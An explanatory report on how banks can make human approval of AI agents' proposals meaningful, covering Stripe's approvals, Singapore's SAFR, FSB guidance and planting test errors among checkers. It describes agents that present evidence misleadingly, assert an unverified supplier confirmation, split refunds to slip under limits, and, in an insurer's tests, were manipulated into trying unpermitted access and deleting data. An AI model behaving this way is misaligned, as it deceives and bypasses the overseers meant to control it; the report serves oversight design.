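In one case study, a large international bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day from card and online payments and its digital banking channels. Its own staff took three months to build an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud, judges how serious they are and writes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before the bank uses it. The case study does not give the number of rules the agent proposes or the share the analysts reject.

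The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier, and the case study credits the agent with part of the fall. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the agent's effect from that of the thousands of fraud warnings the bank sends customers through its app each day, or of criminals changing their targets. Lower losses are also poor evidence that the analysts catch bad rules, because a rule can reduce fraud while also blocking thousands of honest customers.

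The case study mentions approval only for new rules, although the agent also helps update old ones. For example, if a rule blocks certain payments above EUR 500, lowering the threshold to EUR 50 could affect far more customers than a new rule would. A bank that copies this design should also send updates to the analysts for approval.

The case study does not describe the evidence that analysts see with each rule. The most useful evidence would be the past payments that the rule would have stopped, but the agent could present even these misleadingly. In an invented example, the agent proposes to decline card payments above EUR 300 to any shop that began taking cards less than a week ago.

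| Last month's payments | Stopped by the new rule | Of which fraud | Share that was fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200 | 90 | 7.5% |
| Already stopped by existing rules | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |
| **Stopped only by the new rule** | **800** | **20** | **2.5%** |

An analyst who sees only the first row will think the rule is three times as accurate as it is. If the average fraud costs EUR 350, the rule would save EUR 7,000 a month and block 780 honest payments, so it is worth having only if each needless block costs the bank less than about EUR 9.

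Even the last row may overstate how well the rule works, because the agent found the pattern in past payments and the rule will fit those better than future ones. The Financial Stability Board calls this overfitting and lists tests on new data among its practices. The bank could test the rule on weeks the agent had not seen. A new scam may have too few past cases for such a test. The bank could then run the rule for a few days without blocking payments and record what it would have stopped, although any fraud in those days would go through.

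In another of the Board's case studies, a comparison of this kind led a bank to postpone a new machine-learning model for its trading business and keep the existing model. The bank had expected the new model to perform better, but tests showed that it did not do so consistently and that its training data did not represent the data it would meet in use. Staff had proposed the model, rather than an AI agent, but the case shows the value of comparing a proposal with what it would replace.

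### Credit proposals that AI drafts

Credit approvers at a medium-sized regional bank get something closer to an agent-written rationale. The bank's "AI Approver Assistant" extracts figures from small businesses' financial documents, writes a narrative to support the credit decision and looks for signs of risk. It cut the time to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes.

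The assistant extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy. The case study doesn't include a definition of accuracy, but if each figure had an independent 80% chance of being right, about one in nine proposals with ten figures would have no errors. An approver would need to see each figure beside the page it came from. The assistant matched manual reviewers at finding inconsistent data and possible fraud in every test case, but the case study doesn't include the number of test cases.

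Approvers rated more than 70% of the generated text as valuable reference material. This is weak evidence that the text improves their decisions, because crowdworkers also liked explanations that did not make them more accurate. The 15 minutes are the maker's time, not the checker's. If the bank prepares more proposals as a result, each approver will have less time for each one unless the bank hires more approvers.

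### Stripe's two-party approvals

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, explains its approval step to customers in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*. Software connects to Stripe with an API key, a secret code that identifies it. A business can tag a key as belonging to an agent and set stricter rules for that key than for its staff. Suppose an agent handles customer complaints and wants to refund a payment:

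1. The agent asks Stripe to make the refund.
2. If an approval rule covers the refund, Stripe holds it, returns an error to the agent and creates an approval request.
3. The software that made the request can attach a reason. Stripe's example is "Customer support request for Jenny Rosen".
4. A designated reviewer opens the request in a web browser or a phone app and approves or denies it.
5. If the reviewer approves, Stripe makes the refund automatically. If the reviewer denies it, nothing changes. A request that nobody has approved after 14 days expires.

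A rule can also block an action outright. Stripe supplies default approval rules for six things an agent might do: refund a customer, cancel a subscription, convert currency, or start an outbound payment, an outbound transfer or a payout. The defaults don't cover changes to bank accounts, but a business can add a rule for them. It might want to, because the damage in the supplier example began with a change of account.

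A business using Stripe can limit a rule to requests above a certain amount, to requests from agents, or to cases where too many requests arrive within a set period. The last condition helps when an agent splits a large payment. Because only one active rule can apply to an action, the business has to combine the conditions in one rule, for example "above EUR 10,000, or more than three refunds in a day". If an agent then splits a EUR 36,000 refund into four of EUR 9,000, Stripe holds the fourth, but the first three have already gone through.

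Stripe tells reviewers to check the request's "details" but does not list them. The only text it describes in full is the reason given for the request. Since the agent's own software can supply that reason, a reviewer should treat it as written by the agent. Stripe lets administrators write instructions on what a reason should contain. A business could require the customer's complaint number, for example, so that the reviewer can look up the complaint as evidence.

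Users cannot approve their own requests, but an agent counts as a separate actor, so the only user in a business can approve what their own agent proposes. This is sensible for a sole trader, who would otherwise have no check on the agent. In a bank, the person who instructed the agent might share its misunderstanding, just as the three reviewers of the Revlon payment all misunderstood the same thing, so somebody else should approve the action.

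Stripe logs every change to an approval rule and every request, approval and denial. Its list of logged events does not include which details the reviewer opened, and a bank would want that information when evaluating its checkers.

### Singapore's proposal for software checkpoints

Stripe's system lets a business decide which actions need a person's approval, and a framework from Singapore addresses that decision for finance as a whole. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it wrote with financial institutions and technology companies. "Runtime" is the moment when the agent acts. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the framework is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what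 supervisors expect, so banks are not required to follow it.

SAFR is based on the premise that agents work at a speed "beyond practical human intervention", according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. It is meant for agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit, and not for those that only make recommendations, according to Fintech News Singapore. Under SAFR, software examines every action and a person sees only those that trigger a review, whereas in maker-checker approval a person examines every action that the control covers.

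The framework covers what an agent may do, how software assesses an action before it takes effect, when a person steps in, and what the institution records. The table applies these steps to the supplier payment. The bank sets its agents' limits, and the ones in the table are invented.

| Step | Question | The supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | May this agent do this kind of thing? | Yes. It may pay existing suppliers up to EUR 200,000 |
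| Assessment | Does this particular action stay within the bank's policies? | The amount does. The account does not, because it changed less than 30 days ago |
| Human review | Does the result call for a person? | Yes, because of the account |
| Record | What would someone need to reconstruct the decision? | The limits in force, the queued instruction, the result of each check, and what the reviewer saw and decided |

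If the bank had set only the EUR 200,000 limit, the payment would have gone to the thief without anyone seeing it. The approval screen matters only if a trigger sends the payment to a human checker.

Good triggers also make the reviewer's job easier. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments with 20 wrong ones, 200 payments went to new accounts, and 10 of those were fraudulent. A reviewer who saw only these 200 would find one wrong payment in 20, instead of one in 500, and would have much more reason to stay alert, but nobody would look at the other ten wrong payments.

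According to Baker McKenzie, the records should help an institution review a decision, hold someone accountable and put things right when the outcome differs from what it intended. The records therefore need to include what the institution intended. A log of the agent's steps would show that it paid EUR 184,500 to the account ending 9020, but only the original order and the supplier's contract could show that the money should have gone elsewhere. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* notes that the framework addresses what to record "for each decision". If a bank keeps these records for actions that no person reviewed, it can later work out which review triggers were missing.

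### What the Financial Stability Board means by oversight

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board says human oversight is meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. For a checker, ability depends largely on the information in the packet. Authority means the checker can hold a payment without asking the manager who wants it sent. Incentive depends on how the bank judges the checker's work, and the Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of decisions. Judging checkers by how many payments they clear in an hour would reward speed instead.

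The draft is more concrete about agents that handle money. It suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, keeping agents away from payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment, and maintaining an audit trail. It also suggests that firms document the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, and the outcome. These records would be useful to an investigator, but the draft does not specify which of them an approver should see before deciding.

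The Board also asks firms to investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which it calls rubber-stamping. As with the approval figures for Claude Code, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a checker is rubber-stamping, so the bank also has to know how the checker handles wrong proposals.

The final practices appeared on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, firms should now set clear risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and the Board considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. Reuters also reports that the Board dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

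That last change matters for approval because a checker who thinks of the agent as a colleague may assume that it would have mentioned anything odd. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final text also warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An agent's good record may therefore no longer reflect how it behaves. A bank could respond to any new tool or prompt by having people review more of the agent's proposals for a while.

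DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices remain voluntary. It also describes a case from the final report, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An approval step would have helped only if those attempts had to pass through it, so a bank needs to limit an agent's access as well as review its proposals.

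### The cost of human review

The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists "resource effectiveness" among several factors in choosing a form of oversight, alongside risk and legal duties. It says that using AI to help people monitor AI "may become warranted" as firms deploy more of it, and that people remain accountable even then. Its chapter on oversight doesn't estimate what a review costs, although cost is the usual objection to all this review. *The Asian Banker*, a trade publication, took the draft as evidence for that objection. Its article *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* argues that the limits of human review at scale shaped the recommendations, which is a stronger claim than the draft makes.

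The cost depends heavily on which payments a bank sends to a person. The table uses the same 10,000 payments and assumes that each review takes five minutes and an hour of a checker's time costs EUR 50. It also assumes that checkers stop 76% of the wrong payments they see, the rate Hossain's volunteers achieved with the best of the four screens.

| | Review all 10,000 | Review the 200 to new accounts | Extra effort and result of reviewing the rest |
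|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers' time | 833 hours | 17 hours | 817 hours |
| Wrong payments among those reviewed | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong payments stopped | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Time per wrong payment stopped | 55 hours | 2.2 hours | 108 hours |
| Cost per wrong payment stopped | EUR 2,750 | EUR 110 | EUR 5,400 |

Reviewing the payments to new accounts costs little on almost any assumption. Reviewing the rest makes sense only if the average loss from a wrong payment there exceeds EUR 5,400, which may well be true of a bank's large supplier payments but almost certainly not of small card refunds. The estimate probably overstates the benefit of reviewing everything, because Hossain's volunteers judged 12 proposals, half of them bad, and someone who reviews thousands of payments with almost no bad ones will be less alert.

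Reviewing the output of drafting tools also takes staff time. A large insurer in the Board's report receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view on whether it would insure someone. Software now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds instead of one to three days, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. If each review took five minutes, the team would spend about 333 hours a month on them, roughly the working time of two people. The insurer still gains a lot, but leaving out the reviewers' time would overstate the saving.

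Speed is a separate objection, and SAFR relies on it more than on cost. Hiring more checkers would not help with a trading order that is worthless after a second. But an invoice due in two weeks can wait for a person, so the speed of agents doesn't justify dropping approval of supplier payments. The agent can prepare payments overnight, and people can approve them in the morning.

### What the rules require on the screen

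In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI that is separate from SAFR and not limited to finance. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and approval requests that are short and clear instead of long logs. Hossain's experiment gives some support for replacing the raw log, but the screen with only a bare description of the action did worst. A request should therefore show only the decisive facts, with the full record one click away.

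The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover how to present an agent's proposal to a human checker. American banks must still meet the ordinary requirements for internal controls, including the dual controls that examiners look for on wire transfers.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding but applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are high-risk, but the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. An agent that proposes a consumer's credit limit would therefore probably fall under Article 14, while one that proposes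 fraud rules or pays suppliers probably would not. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

| Text | Status | When a person approves | What the approver should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-rule case study | One bank's practice | Every new rule | The proposed rule |
| Stripe | Product manual | Whenever the customer's rules require it | "Details" and an optional reason |
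| SAFR | Industry proposal | When an action triggers review | Its subjects are authority, assessment and records, more than the screen |
| Financial Stability Board, June draft | Voluntary | Above a certain value, or for high-risk actions | Enough to assess the output |
| Singapore's January framework | Voluntary | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | A short, clear request |
| SR 26-2 | US supervisory guidance | Does not cover agents | Nothing specified |
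| Article 14 | EU law, from December 2027 | Depends on the high-risk system | Enough to interpret the output correctly |
| EU rule on dynamic linking | EU law, in force | When a customer authorises an electronic payment | The amount and the payee |

The last requirement in the table is the most specific, and it has nothing to do with AI. Regulators could say exactly what the screen must show because every payment has an amount and a payee. An agent's proposals are more varied, and the fields that matter for a fraud rule are useless for a credit limit. A bank can still list the required fields for each type of action its agents propose, without waiting for a supervisor to do so.

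## A sample packet for one supplier payment, and how to test it

For a supplier payment, the required fields can fit on one screen. The packets below use an invented supplier, Norden Pumps, and invented records. On Tuesday an agent reads an email about Norden's new bank details and changes the account on Norden's record from one ending 4471 to one ending 9020. On Thursday it proposes to pay Norden EUR 184,500 and writes that the supplier has confirmed the change. In fact a thief wrote the email, and nobody has spoken to Norden.

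A weak packet for this payment might look like this:

| Field | What the checker sees |
|---|---|
| Summary | Pay Norden Pumps EUR 184,500 for pump parts, due Friday |
| Agent's reason | "The invoice matches the purchase order, and the supplier has confirmed its new bank details." |
| Decision | Approve or reject |

The agent wrote both the summary and the reason. The account number is missing, and the agent mentions the change only in the sentence where it says the change is nothing to worry about. A checker could look up Norden's last payment and ask colleagues whether anyone had called, but on a busy day few would.

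A fuller packet takes each fact from the system that holds it and puts the agent's text at the bottom:

| Part | What the checker sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | EUR 184,500 to Norden Pumps GmbH, account ending 9020, today. The bank cannot recall it | The payment queue |
| Payee diff | Last payment, in August: account ending 4471. This payment: account ending 9020 | The ledger and the payment queue |
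| Invoice and email | The invoice beside the purchase order, and the email that gave the new account | The document store and the mail server |
| Flag 1 | First payment to an account that changed 2 days ago | A rule that reads the record's change history |
| Flag 2 | The agent proposing this payment also changed the account | The same change history |
| Name check | "No match" for account 9020. Account 4471 returned a match in August | The payee's bank, which the software queries with the name in the signed contract |
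| Call-back | **No record of a call to the supplier.** The bank requires one before a first payment to a changed account | The phone log and the bank's own rule |
| Agent's rationale | "The supplier has confirmed its new bank details", with a link to the log entry behind it | The agent, and the log of its tool calls |

The second flag adapts the old FedLine setting under which nobody who had changed a transfer could verify it.

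The checker starts with the exact action and finds nothing odd about the amount or the payee. The diff shows that Norden's account has changed, and she wants to know why. She opens the invoice and the purchase order, which agree. The email is polite and gives a new phone number for queries. She still can't tell whether Norden wrote the email, since a thief with access to Norden's mailbox would also know about the invoice.

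She learns from the second flag that the agent made the change itself, so perhaps nobody else has checked it. The name check returned "no match", although the old account matched under the same name. The call-back line is empty. She records "hold" as her first view before reading the agent's reasons.

Then she opens the rationale and reads, "The supplier has confirmed its new bank details." This can be true only if somebody heard from Norden, but the phone log contains no call, and the link leads to a log entry for opening the email. The claim is therefore unsupported, and she would find the same problem even if the thief had used an account in a matching name and the payee's bank had confirmed the match.

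The checker calls the number in the signed contract, and Norden's accountant knows nothing about a new account. She rejects the payment, and the bank restores the old account and looks for other records that the agent changed after reading an email. If Norden really had moved to another bank, the call might have taken ten minutes, and the money would still have arrived on time.

### Which choices have evidence behind them

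In the table below, "tested" means somebody measured what happened with and without the feature. "Inferred" means the choice follows from an incident, a calculation or a related experiment. "Untested" means nobody has compared the choice with the alternative.

| Choice | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action from the queue | Tested | Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when Hossain and colleagues added the exact details |
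| Documents beside the payment | Tested, with mixed results | Kim's participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they had sources, but most never opened one |
| Name check | Tested on customers, not on checkers | Misdirected payments fell in the UK, and the effect on fraud was small |
| Diff against the last paid account | Inferred | A comparison of two records exposed the Revlon error |
| Few flags, each with its fact | Inferred | The arithmetic of false alarms, and Citigroup's 711 warnings |
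| Missing call marked as missing | Inferred | One of Hossain's design principles, which the experiment did not test separately |
| Rationale last, linked to the log | Untested | Explanations made people accept wrong answers, but nobody has varied only their position |
| The packet as a whole | Untested | No trial with bank checkers |

Even the tested choices rest mostly on crowdworkers and unpaid volunteers, so a bank should read the label as "worked on somebody".

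One study indirectly supports marking the missing call. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The reviewers were machines, but a person reading a tidy file probably also has trouble noticing what is missing.

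### Planting wrong proposals in the queue

A bank can test its packet by adding wrong proposals to the checkers' ordinary queue, stopping them before execution and counting how many the checkers approve. Asking the checkers whether the packet works would be easier but less reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made errors without any visible sign of failure, and they were often highly confident while missing these errors.

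Auditing a random sample of past decisions also works badly when errors are rare. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, social media platforms commonly measure their moderation this way. Experts recheck a random sample of enforcement decisions, typically to calculate precision, the share that were right. Precision leaves out the harmful posts that nobody acted on, which are the equivalent of wrong payments that a checker approved. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments a month with 20 wrong ones, checkers who approved one wrong payment in ten would let through two a month, so auditors would have to recheck about 30,000 payments to find six.

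A planted test for supplier payments could work like this:

1. A small test team outside the approval chain copies the packet of a real payment and changes one thing, such as the account, the amount or the call-back record.
2. The approval software adds the copy to the queue. It stores the list of plants where neither the checkers nor the agents can read it.
3. A checker decides on it like any other proposal.
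4. The payment system refuses to execute anything on the list, whatever the checker decides. The account also belongs to the bank, so a payment that slipped through would stay inside it.
5. The software then reveals the test. If the checker holds the payment, it does so before the checker calls a real supplier.

The test team should not edit Norden's real record to build a plant, because another agent might read the false account and use it. Plants measure only the unsafe approval rate, so the bank must also follow up the real payments that checkers held and count how many were good.

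Other industries have used this method for years. American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a policy paper on how AI developers hand over work to their own agents. The paper proposes that these companies do something similar by measuring how often staff override deliberately flawed agent proposals. Apollo Research has planted failures to see what the automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no published test of the people behind those monitors.

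The ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a variant called "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. A bank could use this to test whether checkers stand by their objections. When a checker puts a planted payment on hold, the software might add a note saying the supplier has confirmed the account by phone, with no call record attached, and log whether the checker then approves the payment.

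No bank appears to have published results from planting errors among an AI agent's proposals. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB writes that no single formula shows whether a human checkpoint works, and that the industry will need evidence on where people catch material problems. He also cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Spending that much on review without testing it is hard to defend. Checking 60 planted errors a month, at five minutes each, would take five hours of checkers' time, plus the test team's work.

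### How much 60 planted errors can prove

Suppose the checkers approve 6 of 60 planted errors, an unsafe approval rate of 10%. Another 60 plants might have produced three misses or ten. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for shares of this kind, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.10), n is the number of plants (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.132 ± 0.082) ÷ 1.064, or about 5% to 20%.

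If the checkers approve none of the 60 planted cases, the true rate at which they approve such cases may still be above zero. If that rate is r, the chance of no approvals in the test is (1 − r)⁶⁰. At a rate of 5% that chance is 4.6%, so the bank can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 5%. At a rate of 3%, the test would still produce no approvals about one time in six. To be as confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, the bank would need about 300 planted cases with no misses.

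The bank can then estimate how many wrong payments get through:

wrong payments approved per month = payments reviewed × share that are wrong × unsafe approval rate

The table applies this to 10,000 reviewed payments a month, at the earlier assumed error rate and at the Irish fraud rate.

| Result of the test | Unsafe approval rate, with range | If 20 payments in 10,000 are wrong | If 1 payment in 10,000 is wrong |
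|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 60 approved | 10% (5% to 20%) | 2 a month (1 to 4) | One every 10 months (5 to 20) |
| 0 of 60 approved | 0% (up to about 5%) | At most about 1 a month | At most about one every 20 months |

If every wrong payment were as large as Norden's, two a month would cost EUR 369,000, and the range would run from EUR 184,500 to EUR 738,000. A bank that has never tested its checkers can't tell which row applies to it.

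Sixty plants are too few to compare two screens or judge individual checkers. A bank would need about 430 plants per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in unsafe approvals from 10% to 5%. If six checkers get ten plants each and one checker approves a single plant, that checker's true rate of unsafe approvals could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

### Why people miss rare errors

The planted payments belong in the real queue because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists study this by asking people to search pictures for an object, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Checkers would probably catch a larger share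 of wrong payments in a training-room test where half the payments are wrong than in the real queue.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell a target from other objects did not change consistently. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so experience may not protect a bank's checkers either. The size of the effect is less certain, because the shifts were smaller in larger studies, and small studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. Most of the experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of pictures, and few went below 1%, where payment errors lie.

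Boredom is one likely reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

Planting extra targets can help people find rare ones. In experiments reported by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In some rounds, the researchers added pictures that always contained a target, and the students then found more of the real targets while their false alarms stayed rare. Other remedies a bank might try have had disappointing results in the laboratory. The paper reports that forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the tendency to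 miss rare targets, and that studies disagree on whether having two people search helps.

However, the gain depended on what the researchers planted. When students looked for both T and O but every plant was a T, they got no better at finding O. In another experiment, 80% of the plants were one letter and 20% were the other. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted more often, and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. If a bank plants only wrong amounts, its checkers may get better at spotting them but no better at noticing a changed account.

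Searching a picture for a letter is much simpler than judging a payment, so these percentages do not carry over to a bank. The researchers consider it an open question how far the benefit extends to complex tasks. They also recommend telling people about each plant straight after their answer, which improved accuracy, although plants helped even without it. This seems to conflict with the finding by Caruso and colleagues that feedback after every trial makes people more likely to answer "nothing there". The likely explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A bank could tell checkers about each plant immediately, without also confirming each good ordinary payment.

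### What airports have learned about planted threats

Airport security has the longest public record of planting errors in live work. A system called threat image projection adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags and gives the screener feedback on each one. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Screeners at the European airport in that study found 88% of the planted threats.

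A good score on planted cases doesn't guarantee a good score on everything else. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, against 12% for planted images at the same airport. The two figures come from different tests, so neither is necessarily the screeners' true miss rate. American performance data on planted images are classified, so outsiders can't check how well planting images works there. But Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used planted images detected more threats than airports that didn't.

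Screeners also learn to recognise planted images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and they judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the software had placed a weapon so that it seemed to pass through another object. In others, the scene made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The screeners found faults in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those of packed bags.

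Planted errors that are easy to spot as tests make a bank's result look better than it is. If checkers recognise 20 of the 60 planted errors as tests and reject them all, the six they approved came from the other 40, so they approved 15% of the convincing errors, compared with 10% overall. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* says planted tests probably also overstate how many problems reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people act differently when they suspect a test.

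Copying a real packet and changing one fact should produce fewer giveaways than writing a false payment from scratch, much as planted weapons looked more natural in packed bags. The bank's own agent can write the rationale so that it reads like the others. After the software reveals a plant, the bank can also ask checkers whether they had guessed. Sixty plants a month among 10,000 payments would raise the share of wrong proposals from 0.2% to 0.8%, and a checker who reviews 100 payments a day would meet one about every day and a half. If the bank reviews only the 200 payments to new accounts, 60 plants would make up almost a quarter of the queue. Ten a month would be less conspicuous, but the bank would need six months to collect 60 results.

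Even realistic planted errors may differ from the errors that actually occur. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and a bank likewise cannot compare its planted errors with frauds it has not yet discovered. It can base them on its own losses and near misses, and it should report a separate approval rate for each type. Suppose 30 of the 60 planted errors are wrong amounts and 30 are changed accounts, and all six approvals involve a changed account. The overall rate is 10%, but the rate for changed accounts, the type of error that costs Norden's customer EUR 184,500, is 20%, with a range of about 10% to 37%. Deleted call-back records need their own group, because an omission is probably the hardest error to see.

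Some checkers will resent being tested with fake payments, particularly if the bank keeps the tests secret or ties pay to the score. The bank can tell staff that it plants errors without telling them when. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion column, recommends using measurements of reviewers to develop them, not to punish them, and suggests collections of planted errors for safe practice. Another reason not to punish checkers for their scores is that a score based on ten planted errors can't separate a careless checker from an unlucky one.

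Checkers won't necessarily resent planted payments, either. Becker and colleagues cite baggage screeners who said planted images made their work more engaging. A bank checker who sees a real fraudulent payment only once every hundred days might welcome an occasional planted one, provided the bank fixes the packet when several people miss the same plant. If five out of six checkers approve a payment to a changed account, the problem is more likely that the screen doesn't make the change clear.
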